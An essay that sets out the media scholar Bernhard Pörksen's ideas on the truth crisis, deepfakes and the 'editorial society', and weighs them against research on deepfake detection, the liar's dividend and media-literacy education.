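# Bernhard Pörksen on generative AI, deepfakes and trust in evidence

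## Who Pörksen is and the ideas he brought to the AI debate

Bernhard Pörksen, born in 1969, is a German media scholar who studies how digital media change public debate. He has held a chair in media studies at the University of Tübingen since 2008, writes essays for newspapers and magazines, and gives frequent interviews. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has also commented on what happens to public trust when software can produce text, images and speech in anyone's name. His comments draw mostly on ideas from a 2018 book about nervousness and doubt online and from *Truth Is the Invention of a Liar*, a much earlier book he wrote with a philosopher-scientist.

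The University of Tübingen's profile *Prof Dr. Bernhard Pörksen* lists media scandals, media ethics and the staging of politics among his research topics. He studied German, journalism and biology in Hamburg, took his doctorate in 1999 with a study of the language of neo-Nazi media, and became a professor in Hamburg in 2002. Much of his later work deals with scandal. In *The Unleashed Scandal*, he and his colleague Hanne Detel argued that anybody can now set off a scandal and that its victim need not be famous. In *Die Empörungsgesellschaft* ("The Outrage Society"), Pörksen describes a shift from "media democracy" to "outrage democracy", in which the next scandal is always close. In 2024 and 2025 he wrote a column for the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, often about the magazine's own coverage. His book *Zuhören* ("Listening") appeared in 2025. *Bernhard Pörksen, Medienwissenschaftler und Autor*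 (2026), a programme page of the Austrian public radio station Ö1, summarises his idea of real listening as democracy on a small scale and an acceptance of difference.

Pörksen writes for readers outside academia on principle. In a 2018 essay he urged scholars in the humanities and social sciences to give up their taboo on pointed language and relearn how to write polemics and quick interventions. His remarks on AI are therefore likely to be sharply phrased, and the evidence for each needs to be judged separately.

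### The terms of the debate

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces new text, images, sound or video on request after training on large collections of examples. Synthetic media are text, images, sound or video made or altered by AI, whether or not anyone means to deceive. *A new face of political advertising* (2025) looked for AI-generated images in the Instagram posts of the large German parties and their youth organisations from the six weeks before the 2025 federal election. Such images count as synthetic media even if no voter mistakes them for photographs.

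The narrower word "deepfake" means an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The best-known example, according to *Bot or not*, an article on research at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, is a video in which Barack Obama appears to speak words he never said.

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Pörksen's example is the American tobacco industry, which for decades ran campaigns claiming that smoking was harmless and nicotine was not addictive. Misinformation is false content spread without that intent, as when someone forwards a rumour about a crime in good faith. Both terms concern motive, not technique. A lie typed by hand is still disinformation, and a campaign picture made with AI may fool nobody.

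### An early conversation about AI

Pörksen took up the subject of AI more than twenty years before ChatGPT, working with Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy. Weizenbaum became famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was later one of the sharpest critics of AI research.

In *Das Menschenbild der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, Pörksen (2000) asked Weizenbaum about the view of human beings behind artificial intelligence. He began by distinguishing researchers who try to imitate human intelligence from those who expect machines to surpass it and become the standard that people fall short of. Weizenbaum found both attitudes in the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had called the brain merely a "meat machine" and had also described humans as a botched design. Weizenbaum also criticized the roboticist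 Hans Moravec, who believed that a mind could one day move into a robot and leave its body behind.

Pörksen asked whether anyone should take such forecasts seriously when much of this sounded absurd. Weizenbaum feared the view of human beings that came with the forecasts, because it was already spreading. In this view, a person is a machine that science will soon decode and then improve. He saw no need to fear that people would end up as the pets of robots. He accepted comparing a brain to a machine but objected to the words "nothing but", because they turn a useful comparison into a complete description.

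Pörksen challenged Weizenbaum several times. Weizenbaum had likened Moravec's ideas to Nazi thinking, and Pörksen told him that the analogy did not really convince him. He pointed out that people have long called the heart a pump without harm, and that individuals are not helpless before a metaphor. He also suggested that connectionism, the school that builds neural networks able to learn, had a less crude idea of intelligence. Today's generative AI descends from that school. Weizenbaum did not believe that the school had become any more modest. When Pörksen wondered whether people might draw confidence from everything machines could not do, Weizenbaum called that a fatal mistake, because it again measured human beings against machines. That answer has aged well, now that the list of things machines cannot do is much shorter.

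The English version of the interview, *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* (Pörksen, 2023), appeared in October 2023, Weizenbaum's centenary year. By then, the excitement over ChatGPT had led many people to remember ELIZA, according to *Fostering Societal Values in Digital Times*, the editorial of the centenary special issue. But the interview is older and is not about generative AI, and the two men did not discuss forged recordings or trust in evidence. Pörksen's questions do not amount to a theory, but he summed up Weizenbaum's worry in a phrase of his own, a "wordless ideology" that enters the world together with a technology. He meant a belief that nobody states and that people absorb by living with the machines. He applied the same phrase to social media in 2018.

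### A constructivist who defends facts

Pörksen's first small book, published in German in 1998, was a series of conversations with Heinz von Foerster, a founder of constructivism. Von Foerster came from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Constructivism holds that observers help make what they take for reality. One of its starting points is that a nerve cell encodes how strong a stimulus is but not what caused it, so the brain has to put together the colours, sounds and objects a person experiences. Von Foerster therefore wrote, in a much-quoted sentence, that the environment as we perceive it is our invention.

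Pörksen's constructivist background seems to leave him badly placed to complain about fakes, because if every reality is somebody's construction, a deepfake might be just one more. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, a number of writers made a similar accusation against postmodern and constructivist thinkers as a group. The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris had already written that populists made real what postmodernists had dreamed of. Pörksen responded in the newspaper *Die Zeit* in 2017, with the question of whether "we" were to blame as the headline, and at greater length in the essay *Die neuen Wahrheitskriege* ("The New Truth Wars", 2018).

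Part of his answer is that the charge lacks evidence. The accusers, Pörksen writes, keep citing the same five quotations, and nobody has ever seen Trump reading the philosopher Richard Rorty. But he concedes that he had watched sentences such as "there is no truth" become a creed that students repeated in university seminars. Von Foerster, who survived the Nazi years in Berlin as a so-called quarter-Jew, had wanted constructivism to counter dogma. He told Pörksen that what people called constructivism should remain a sceptical attitude towards what realists take for granted. Pörksen once proposed that he crown his work by dismantling constructivism itself. Von Foerster laughed, thought about it and declined, because he saw that such an attack would make him as grim as his opponents.

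Pörksen's more important argument is about how political liars use doubt. A consistent sceptic also doubts his own position. Trump and Vladimir Putin, in Pörksen's description, doubt whatever inconveniences them but never what they want to enforce. He calls this mixture "postmodern fundamentalism" and traces its method to public relations rather than philosophy. The tobacco industry and the deniers of man-made climate change worked in three steps. First they attacked the recognised experts and institutions. Then they built up pseudo-experts and seemingly neutral organisations, which helped turn established findings into matters of opinion. Finally, they celebrated the doubt they had produced while continuing to push their own dogma. In response, Pörksen wants scholars to stop fighting over schools of thought and to defend an open society and "empirically secured knowledge".

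In his book of the same year, Pörksen is equally blunt in criticizing media theorists who see only simulation and spectacle, and says anyone who explains away real terror as a media fiction is a cynic. People really bleed, he writes, and they die in bombardments whether or not a shaky phone video reaches anyone. He is more cautious about truth itself. Johach (2019), in *Review Bernhard Pörksen*, quotes his key formula, that truth is a construct, inevitably bound to its time but by no means arbitrary.

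The book offers a practical criterion for judging one construct less arbitrary than another, though the essay gives no philosophical one. The criterion lies in the routines of good journalism (checking sources, researching a claim, testing facts), which Pörksen values because they can shake people out of their preconceptions. This fits constructivism better than it may seem to, since someone who thinks every observer is partial has a strong reason to want a second source. A realist will reply that checking only works because there is something to check against, and Pörksen deliberately stays out of that dispute. He may not need to settle it for an argument about forged evidence, which requires only that some claims survive a check and others do not.

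### The truth crisis

*Die große Gereiztheit* ("The Great Irritability", 2018) takes its title from a chapter of Thomas Mann's novel *The Magic Mountain*, in which the patients of a sanatorium grow quarrelsome on the eve of the First World War. The English edition appeared in 2022 as *Digital Fever*. Its subject is the internet and social media in general. Pörksen argues that networks have brought people unbearably close to one another's opinions, sufferings and rages, and he sorts the consequences into five crises, one to a chapter:

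- **Truth:** certainties become more and more questionable.
- **Discourse:** established journalism loses its power to decide what reaches the public, and the limits of what people can say shift.
- **Authority:** politicians and other supposed role models become visible in all their ordinariness and contradictions.
- **Comfort:** nobody can shut out other people's worlds any longer. Pörksen sets this "filter clash" against the popular idea that everyone lives in a sealed filter bubble.
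- **Reputation:** anyone at all can become the object of mass attention and attack.

He insists that these crises do good as well as harm, because the conditions that expose harmless people to a mob also give victims a voice and can bring down despots.

"Truth crisis" (*Wahrheitskrise*) is his term for growing uncertainty about what is true under digital conditions. He argues that the older media world quietly supported the classical idea of truth, because a fairly small number of editors decided what was published and documents were comparatively stable. Digital material is easy to copy, alter and detach from its source. Editors have meanwhile lost influence and money. According to the essay, the United States had almost five public relations workers for every journalist, and about 60 cents of each advertising dollar there went to Google or Facebook.

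On a phone, a lie and a careful report arrive in the same stream and look much the same, usually with nothing to show which source deserves belief. The layout suggests that all claims have equal standing, though no one asserts it. This is the "wordless ideology" again, and Pörksen calls it the "equivalence doctrine", a term he borrows from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. In what he calls information laundering, people copy an invented claim, link to it and cite one another until its origin is no longer visible and it reaches the centre of public debate looking respectable. His example is "Pizzagate", the invented story that leading American Democrats ran a child abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria.

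The book's main example is a case from Berlin in January 2016. A 13-year-old girl who had been missing for about thirty hours told her mother that three foreign-looking men had abducted and raped her. She had in fact spent the night at a friend's home. Within two days the rumour had spread across Russian-speaking networks in Germany, along with the claim that politicians and the press were hiding the crime. A crowd turned up at a refugee shelter and someone injured a guard. Russian state television took up the story, some 700 people demonstrated outside the Chancellery, and on 26 January the Russian foreign minister accused the German authorities of not really pursuing the case. A few days later prosecutors stated that the girl had invented the story.

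Two details matter for the later argument about AI. First, people circulated an amateur video as a kind of documentary proof of how bad things had become, although it had been online since 2009 and had nothing to do with the girl. The false context made it misleading without any forgery. Second, some media hinted that relatives who spoke in public might be actors. Pörksen notes that no one could verify this, and he takes the suspicion itself as a sign of general insecurity.

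In the book, Pörksen lists "image and video forgery" first among the reasons why certainties are becoming questionable, ahead of paid trolls, the activities of intelligence services, fake profiles, automated accounts and propaganda. The phrase covers forgery by any technique, and it would have made sense to German readers in 2018 without generative AI. In *Politische Öffentlichkeit, Desinformation und das Problem von Deepfakes*, Kusche recalls the 2015 uproar over a video in which the Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis appeared to show Germany his middle finger. The satirist Jan Böhmermann then claimed to have faked the gesture, and others soon doubted that claim too.

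The chapter on truth opens with the Turing test of 1950, in which a person exchanges messages with an unseen partner and has to judge whether it is a human or a machine. Pörksen mentions Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine and that the University of Reading declared in 2014 to have passed. He is interested in the view of the test's critics that it reveals little about the intelligence of machines and a great deal about how well people can tell where a message comes from. He sees anyone reading online as being in the same position as the test's judge. He meant the test as an image for digital life in general, not as a forecast of ChatGPT.

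The chapter's subtitle refers to "felt manipulation", or "the suspicion of manipulation" in the English contents page of Pörksen's *Digital Fever*. Such a suspicion can grow while the number of forgeries stays the same, so counting fakes would neither confirm nor refute his diagnosis. Surveys of trust would be a better test, but he builds his case mostly from episodes, and Johach notes that most of them are American. Pörksen rejects the idea that an age of facts has given way to a "post-factual" one, since lies and false reports have always existed. On Johach's reading, the change lies in speed and in the way reports become separated from their origins, so that finding out what is true takes more work. Johach also thinks the book is too gentle on the companies behind social media.

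Pörksen treats the crisis as something people can act on. In a new foreword to *Die große Gereiztheit*, he describes his contemporaries as powerful in media but not yet mature in using them (Pörksen, 2021). He defines media maturity (*Medienmündigkeit*) as the ability to judge sources and publish responsibly, and he calls a society that has learned it the "editorial society".

The five crises are less consistent with one another than the chapters suggest. Politicians lose authority, and private people lose their reputations, because a phone recording exposes them and everyone believes it. Pörksen even writes of the "irrefutable evidence" that digital media produce. But the truth crisis gives people reasons to doubt any recording, and a politician caught on camera could exploit that doubt. Both claims could hold in 2018 because a convincing fake video still took skill and effort.

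## How fakes could weaken trust in genuine evidence

In the years after ChatGPT appeared, it became possible to make a convincing fake video in a few minutes without specialist skills. Pörksen's 2018 book had described a tension between treating recordings as proof and doubting any recording, and this tension now became a practical problem. But there are several steps between easy forgery and public doubt about genuine material, and Pörksen has spoken about only some of them.

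### What Pörksen has said about deepfakes

Pörksen's most direct dated remarks come from the autumn of 2024. Generative AI was the main subject of that year's Medientage München, a media congress held from 23 to 25 October. According to Medientage München's *Realities* (2024), artificially generated realities were becoming a commodity and required new concepts of truth. Pörksen complained there that politicians and society had no adequate answer in media education to the upheaval AI was bringing. On 8 November, the congress's podcast, *This is Media NOW*, published his conversation with Lars Gräßer of the Grimme Institute, which works on media literacy.

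In the podcast he spoke of a "democratisation of media manipulation", meaning that anyone can now spread the most absurd stories. He said that before ChatGPT, people encountered AI mainly as the algorithms that sort their social media feeds in the background, but now they make things with it themselves. He also said that Iran, China, North Korea and Russia were using troll armies and deepfakes to push into Western networks and wash away ideas of truth. According to a written account of the podcast, he also warned that teaching people to look behind every claim can go wrong, because they may end up questioning everything without finding answers quickly enough.

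Ten days later, on 18 November, he was on the ZDF evening news to discuss Elon Musk's coming role in Donald Trump's administration. He called disinformation powerful, but his subject was the merging of media and political power in one man's hands. In an interview from autumn 2026, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Medienforscher zieht im Interview düstere Bilanz*, he describes a society stuck in "digital puberty", helpless against disinformation and mighty technology companies. Neither statement is about AI. The apparent shift in his emphasis from forgers to platform owners is mostly due to the different occasions, and Musk had already come up in the podcast. One conversation about deepfakes is too little evidence to show that he changed his mind.

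### The argument by premise

Written out in full, the argument that fakes damage trust in genuine evidence has four premises:

1. Convincing fakes are cheap. Pörksen says this himself, in the phrase about democratised manipulation.
2. People cannot reliably spot them. He takes for granted that some deepfakes work, but the support for this premise has to come from research.
3. People know that they cannot spot fakes, and therefore begin to doubt genuine material too. Pörksen comes close to this with his warning about questioning everything, and in 2018 with his idea of "felt manipulation". In neither place does he say that deepfakes are the cause.
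4. People with something to hide take advantage of the doubt. The American legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron supplied this one in 2019, under the name "liar's dividend".

Much of the public debate conflates four different effects that deepfakes can have. Suppose a video shows a mayor accepting an envelope of cash. If the video is a deepfake and a voter believes it, she has been deceived. If she cannot decide whether it is real, she is unsure, which may be quite reasonable. If she then discounts later videos before watching them, she has developed a general distrust of evidence. And if the video is genuine but the mayor keeps his job by calling it a deepfake, he has benefited from the liar's dividend. He can do this even if nobody has made a deepfake of him, because voters only need to have heard of deepfakes.

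How much doubt would be reasonable? Some invented numbers, which are not Pörksen's, give a feel for it. Take 10,000 rumours, each about an event with a 10% chance of having happened. In 1,000 cases the event took place, and in half of those somebody filmed it, which gives 500 genuine videos. In the other 9,000 cases nothing happened, but a forger sometimes produces a video anyway. If *f* is the share of these cases with a fake, then

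P(event | video) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × *f*).

When *f* is 0.1%, there are 9 fakes beside the 500 genuine videos, and an event shown in a video is 98% likely to have happened. When *f* is 5%, there are 450 fakes, and the likelihood falls to 53%. The genuine videos are unchanged, but they have lost much of their value as proof because there are so many more fakes.

If a newsroom checks every video and passes 90% of the genuine ones and 2% of the fakes, it publishes 450 genuine videos and 9 fakes. An event shown in a published video is then again 98% likely to have happened. However, the newsroom also rejects 50 genuine videos, which never appear. If a video fails the check, the event is about 10% likely to have happened, as it was before anyone saw any footage.

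The example also separates justified doubt from excessive doubt. A viewer who believes that *f* is 5% when it is 0.1% will treat a nearly conclusive video as if it left the odds at 50-50. Her overestimate of how much others forge is enough to cause this, even if forgery does not increase.

### Can people tell?

Retouching once required highly specialised experts but now takes a few clicks, according to a statement by Bernhard Rohleder, head of the German digital industry association Bitkom, in the trade publication Euro Security. *A new face of political advertising* examines AI images from the 2025 German election campaign. The images were mostly photorealistic and often lacked a clear label, and the far-right AfD used them most. Most voters scrolling through Instagram probably had no particular reason to examine them.

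The best overview of the second premise is a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues. They pooled 56 papers with some 86,000 participants and found that people correctly classified material as real or fake about 55.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Accuracy was about 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. Most of the fakes in those experiments came from generators that are now obsolete, so people probably do worse today. Maria Pawelec, who has studied deepfakes since 2020, says in Südwest Presse's *Tübingerin forscht zu Deepfakes* that nobody can recognise a well-made deepfake by eye or ear any more.

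In the worked example, a viewer who is right 55% of the time, on genuine videos and fakes alike, would raise the probability of the event from 53% to about 58%. Such a small gain hardly justifies the effort of checking details like people's fingers for signs of fakery.

Detection software is less dependable than one might hope. In a workshop report by the German media education association, GMK (2026), the workshop leader describes asking ChatGPT what makes an image look especially realistic, having it turn the answer into a prompt for an image generator, and fooling a detector with the result. Different detectors often disagreed widely about the same picture. Generators also have a built-in advantage, because a developer can train one against an existing detector until its output passes, leaving the detector out of date. To stop 98% of fakes, a newsroom would therefore have to rely largely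 on traditional checks of who filmed a scene, where and when, and whether anyone else saw it.

### Does doubt spread to genuine recordings?

The whole argument depends on this premise, but the evidence for it is thinner. In the Bitkom survey, which dates from the spring of 2024 or earlier, 70% agreed that photos and videos can no longer be trusted. About 60% saw deepfakes as a threat to democracy, and 44% said that one had already fooled them, a figure that leaves out anyone who was fooled and never found out. But people who say that photos and videos can't be trusted may still believe nearly every video they see, and 55% also saw good uses for deepfakes, such as in film and art. CAIS's *Deepfakes between concern, trust and narratives about the future* (2026), an announcement from a German internet research centre, reported that there were still few empirical studies of how society perceives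 deepfakes.

In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some saw a short, deceptive cut, and others saw the full version, which reveals the trick. Only about one in six believed Obama had really said the words, but more than a third of those who saw a deceptive cut were unsure, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw the full version. People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. However, all the participants had watched a fake, and some hesitation about a fake is desirable.

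The more telling test is how people judge real footage. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow informed some Americans about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The information did not help participants identify the manipulated videos, but it made them more inclined to call any video fake, including the genuine ones. This illustrates the third premise, though only on a small scale and for the length of a survey.

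In experiments published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that a deepfake about a scandal that never happened convinced somewhat under half of their American participants, about as many as an invented text or audio report did. When participants had to sort real videos from fakes, party loyalty strongly affected their accuracy on the real ones but hardly affected it on the fakes. People tended to reject genuine footage that embarrassed their own side. If that holds more widely, the doubt is selective. It is closer to what Pörksen described in Trump and Putin, who doubt only what is inconvenient, than to a general loss of belief in everything.

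Viewers can apparently be swayed by a video even when they distrust it, a possibility the four premises do not account for. In three experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned some of them that it was fake. Many still relied on the confession when they judged the person, including some who had accepted the warning.

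### The liar's dividend and the Harris photograph

On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris held a campaign rally at Detroit's airport before a crowd that local reporters put at about 15,000. Four days later Trump wrote on his platform Truth Social that nobody had been there and that Harris had "A.I.'d" a photograph of the crowd. As proof he pointed to the lack of people reflected in the side of her aircraft. Reporters and agency photographers had recorded the same crowd from other angles, and Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at Berkeley, found no sign that the picture was AI-generated.

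The photograph was real, so anyone who believed Trump was deceived by his written accusation rather than by a deepfake. Someone who saw only the photograph and the accusation might have been unsure until they found a second picture. General distrust would mean that people then began to doubt other crowd photographs too, but the episode provides no measurement of whether they did.

Trump's claim is also an unusual case of the liar's dividend, since the term usually describes someone escaping blame for his own conduct, and Trump was denying a rival's success. He tried to profit by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, but whether he gained anything is unknown. The number of independent witnesses made this a poor case for the tactic. In the worked example with *f* at 5%, a second independent recording raises the probability that the event happened from 53% to 92%. One forger can make two videos,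 but not the footage of several competing news agencies.

A lone recording of a private conversation is much easier to disown. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed as fabrications two leaked audio recordings in which a voice like his accused members of his own party of corruption. Specialists who examined the recordings for the news site *Rest of World* judged the second authentic but could not determine whether the first was. Sam Gregory's human rights organisation WITNESS runs a rapid response group for such disputes. In his talk *Deepfakes*, Gregory (2025) treats false claims that factual material was made with AI as a threat alongside deepfakes themselves.

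Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real evidence fake. They presented real political scandals, either as written reports or on video, followed by different responses from the politician. When the scandal was reported in writing, calling it fake raised support for the politician and worked better than silence or an apology. When it was shown on video, the claim mostly failed. The false denials did not lower people's general trust in the media, so the experiments don't show that a politician's successful lie leads to a wider loss of trust.

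These experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when most people still thought video was hard to forge. In the worked example, the denial "that video is fake" would be true in 9 cases out of 509 when *f* is 0.1%, and in 450 out of 950 when *f* is 5%. A sensible voter should ignore the denial at 0.1% but take it seriously at 5%. Video may therefore no longer protect against liars as well as it did in 2022. Repeating the experiments with today's audiences would show whether it does.

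### Machine-written text

Text has never been as strong a form of proof as a recording. People could always type a false sentence under someone else's name, so readers have relied on signatures, archives or publishers to authenticate what they read. That may be why denial worked against the written scandal reports, which are testimony that the accused can dismiss as a lie.

Readers cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman had 4,600 people judge short self-descriptions, like those on dating and job sites, and the participants did no better than chance. In a more recent study, reported in ntv's *KI überzeugt bei Debatten mehr als echte Politiker* (2026), language models that imitated politicians came across as more convincing and more authentic than the politicians themselves. A statement can therefore seem authentic when it isn't,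 which is a problem for anyone who judges it by whether it "sounds like" the speaker.

Machine-written text mainly puts trust in authorship at risk. After a dispute over AI-written texts at the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, Niewendick (2026) argued in *KI und die neuen Grenzen im Journalismus* that secret use of AI endangers trust in journalism. A reader can feel cheated about who vouched for the facts in such an article, even though the facts may all be correct. Pörksen's phrase about democratised manipulation is broad enough to cover text, but his remark about ideas of truth concerns troll armies and deepfakes.

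### The sceptics

Several researchers think the alarm about AI and disinformation is exaggerated. Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist, said in the University of Bamberg's *Interview on Artificial Intelligence and ChatGPT* that the impact of disinformation depends on many factors, and that the difficulty of producing it is only one of them. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that more false content would not necessarily mean that people see more of it, since the supply already far exceeds what anyone reads and most people consume little of it. They added that better fakes may change little, because crude ones already satisfy those who want to believe them, and that personalised messages persuade less than their makers hope.

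Newer data have weakened the second of these points more than the others. Language models that seem more authentic than the real politicians are a different tool from the crude fake of 2023, although seeming authentic in a study does not show that they can change votes. The argument about demand has held up better. Stalder (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Öffentlichkeit*, also insists that people use AI to push public debate their way, and that AI is not taking over the debate by itself. Deutschlandfunk's *Deepfakes und Bot-Armeen* (2026) has a more worried tone and describes AI as fuel for false reports that were already politically explosive.

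But the sceptics mostly address the worry that deepfakes will deceive people, whereas Pörksen's older worry was about suspicion, which constant talk of deepfakes can increase. GMK's workshop report mentions teachers who no longer know whom to trust, and teachers at a deepfake workshop have presumably heard more warnings than most people. This gives the sceptics an argument against Pörksen, because if telling people about deepfakes makes them reject genuine videos, as it did in experiments by Ternovski and his colleagues, then public warnings about a loss of truth may add to that loss. Pörksen's remark about people who question everything suggests that he has seen this danger.

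## What he expects for democracy and journalism, and what he proposes

Even if doubt about recordings spreads, a further argument is needed to show that it damages democracy. The argument is that citizens can hold an official to account only if most of them accept roughly the same facts. In the example of the mayor and his envelope of cash, voters may disagree about whether he should lose his job for taking the money, and an election can settle that. If half of them also think the video is fake, they are no longer arguing about the same event. The vote then shows which account more people believe, and the mayor can escape the consequences if his supporters outnumber his opponents.

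### Shared facts

In *Desinformation tötet* ("Disinformation Kills"), an essay for World Press Freedom Day 2022, Pörksen applied similar reasoning to long crises such as climate change. He wrote that solving them takes a basic consensus about reality, a shared focus and long-term thinking. He believed that propaganda and the platforms' algorithms were together destroying the ability of whole societies to talk and plan. The essay appeared half a year before ChatGPT and mentions fake videos only once, among the things new TikTok users saw about the war in Ukraine. He added AI to the argument in 2024, with his podcast remark about hostile states and deepfakes, but did not explain the steps in between.

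He is too sure of some of his examples. He treats it as fact that Putin's trolls helped Trump win in 2016. Gregory Eady and colleagues tested this in 2023 by matching survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users with the Russian posts in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

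Pörksen also does not say how much agreement a democracy needs. The kind of doubt probably matters more than the amount. In the American experiments on party loyalty, people tended to reject genuine footage that embarrassed their own side, which leaves each camp with its own set of facts. That is worse for a common debate than if everyone distrusted all videos equally and both camps were equally ignorant. This selective doubt depends on partisanship at least as much as on AI.

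The philosopher Cristina Lafont doubts that the media are the underlying cause of division. Writing in APuZ (2023), a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, she notes that people also sort themselves offline, by where they live and whom they like to talk to. Early in the pandemic, television news was the main source of false information about Covid-19 in the United States, followed by Facebook. If something deeper, such as growing inequality, is dividing people, better rules for platforms will not be enough to reunite them.

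### The 2025 federal election

*A new face of political advertising* also examines what the parties used their AI images for. The AfD, which used them most, did so mainly to send emotional and ideological messages, reinforce its existing narratives and mobilise supporters. Such images work differently from forged evidence. A photorealistic picture of an invented happy family, for example, contains no claim that anyone could check, so a voter who learns that the family does not exist has no factual claim to reject. She may still trust the next photograph a little less, especially if the first was not labelled as AI-generated. The study analysed posts, so it cannot show whether voters reacted that way.

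Hoax videos about the election appeared elsewhere in the last days of the campaign. One seemed to show postal ballots in Leipzig that omitted the AfD, and another seemed to show someone in Hamburg shredding votes for the party. German security authorities suspected a Russian operation known as Storm-1516. The videos fit Pörksen's description of hostile states far better than the Instagram pictures do, but a forger needed only printed paper and a phone to make them.

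In both cases people with a political aim chose the message, which supports the argument of Stalder, a professor at the Zurich University of the Arts. He insists that AI is not autonomous and will not become so, though he grants that AI "slop", low-quality mass-produced content, is everywhere. His prediction is less certain than his claim about the present, since an AI agent can already write and post by itself once someone has started it. But a person or organisation still has to want the result, and rules can apply to them.

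AI can also distort a debate without forging any evidence. The researchers who found that imitated politicians seemed more convincing than real ones warned that AI could make political debates easy to manipulate, ntv reported. If machines wrote a large share of the contributions, citizens would get facts wrong about what their representatives and neighbours think. In Deutschlandfunk's *Miriam Meckel* (2026), the media scholar Miriam Meckel argues that the same technology could make democracy more accessible, direct and pragmatic. If Stalder is right, her hope and Pörksen's fear are both predictions about who will use the tools better.

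### Newsroom rules for everyone

In January 2015, two gunmen attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris. Jordi Mir, a Parisian, filmed them from his window as they killed a policeman, Ahmed Merabet, soon afterwards. He uploaded the 42-second video to Facebook and deleted it 15 minutes later, but within the hour it was on French television. Merabet's brother asked the broadcasters how they dared to show it, and Mir apologised to the family, calling what he had done a stupid reflex.

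Pörksen opens his essay in APuZ with this story. The essay sets out his ideal of the editorial society, drawing on texts from 2018 and earlier. The video was genuine, and the case is about the decision to publish it. Some commentators had called for an "ethics of sharing". Pörksen thinks they raised the right question but answered it wrongly, because such an ethics addresses only the person holding the phone. Mir, the broadcasters and Facebook had all played a part, so he wants all three to have obligations.

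An editorial society, by his definition, is one in which the norms and principles of an idealised journalism have become a normal part of general education. He took the term from the media scholar John Hartley but rejects Hartley's assumption that people become journalists more or less automatically once they can publish. They have to learn certain rules first:

- Check before publishing.
- Analyse the sources, including the interests of informants and the spin of public relations people.
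- Hear the other side, and try to get beyond one's own prejudices.
- Keep to what is relevant, and keep it in proportion.
- Be sceptical of ideologies, large and small.
- Expose real abuses of power, but respect privacy and the presumption of innocence, and do not pillory people for trivial lapses.

THE NEW INSTITUTE's *Bernhard Pörksen*, a profile from his fellowship there in 2024 and 2025, adds the two-source rule and striving for transparency. Pörksen acknowledges that journalists break these rules, and mentions reporters who hound bereaved families for photographs, but he thinks ideals still have value when people violate them.

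The two-source rule is the most useful of these against deepfakes, as the case of the Harris photograph showed, because scepticism without a second source only produces more doubt.

### The school subject

Pörksen wants pupils to learn all this in a subject of its own, which he proposed in *Die Zeit* in March 2016. In the 2023 essay he calls it a laboratory of the editorial society, a place to study public life without commercial interests or the pressure of real time. The subject would combine ethics, social psychology, media studies and computer science in four parts. Pupils would start with the history of media from writing to the computer, and how each new medium changed knowledge and authority. They would then study power in the digital world, including platform monopolies, algorithms and the automation of work. The third part, which he calls an "applied science of error", would use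 forgeries, misjudgements, groupthink and confirmation bias to show how knowledge comes about and goes wrong. In the last part, pupils would practise judging sources, anticipating what a post may set off, arguing fairly, and protecting their privacy and concentration.

That curriculum does not cover generative AI, although the essay came out almost a year after ChatGPT. In the 2024 podcast, which did deal with generative AI, he criticised German education policy as neither decisive nor lasting. He complained that each school was inventing its own approach and that politicians had not decided whether they wanted media education with clear values or technical games. AI made his demand more urgent but did not change its content much.

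Pörksen is still calling for media maturity to be taught as a school subject. He did so in August in *Gegen das Floskel-Fieber* (2026) ("Against the Fever of Empty Phrases"), an eleven-minute radio item on Deutschlandfunk Kultur. In October he explained to Stuttgarter Zeitung how people develop media maturity and what journalistic thinking has to do with it.

Money is one obstacle. On ZDF in November 2024, Pörksen mocked the idea that Germany could cope with a media revolution on the scale of the printing press by dropping a few pallets of iPads on its schools. In bildungsklick's *Medienbildung in Schulen massiv stärken!*, the children's charity Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk and GMK call for at least 800 million euros a year for media education in schools. The federal and state governments' latest programme for digital schools, worth five billion euros until 2030, spends about that much each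 year on everything, including devices.

A more basic objection is that the lessons may not work against good fakes. According to the University of Erfurt's *Interview with the Salzburger Nachrichten*, Professor Thiel, who holds its chair in democracy and digital policy, doubts that individual media literacy is a possible or even sensible defence against audio deepfakes, and would rather see more thought go into regulation. The detection studies support his doubts about relying on eyes and ears. Pörksen's approach depends less on the senses, because he wants people to ask where a recording came from, and he does not rely on individuals alone. But a private citizen who hears a leaked phone call can't ring the minister's office or find a second witness. She can refrain from sharing it and wait for someone who can check it. Media maturity then largely means knowing whom to rely on, so the reform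 of journalism matters more to his plan than the school subject.

The lessons could also do harm. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues published experiments with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, testing fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All three made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true information. The "science of error", which presents many forgeries and misjudgements, could easily have the same effect.

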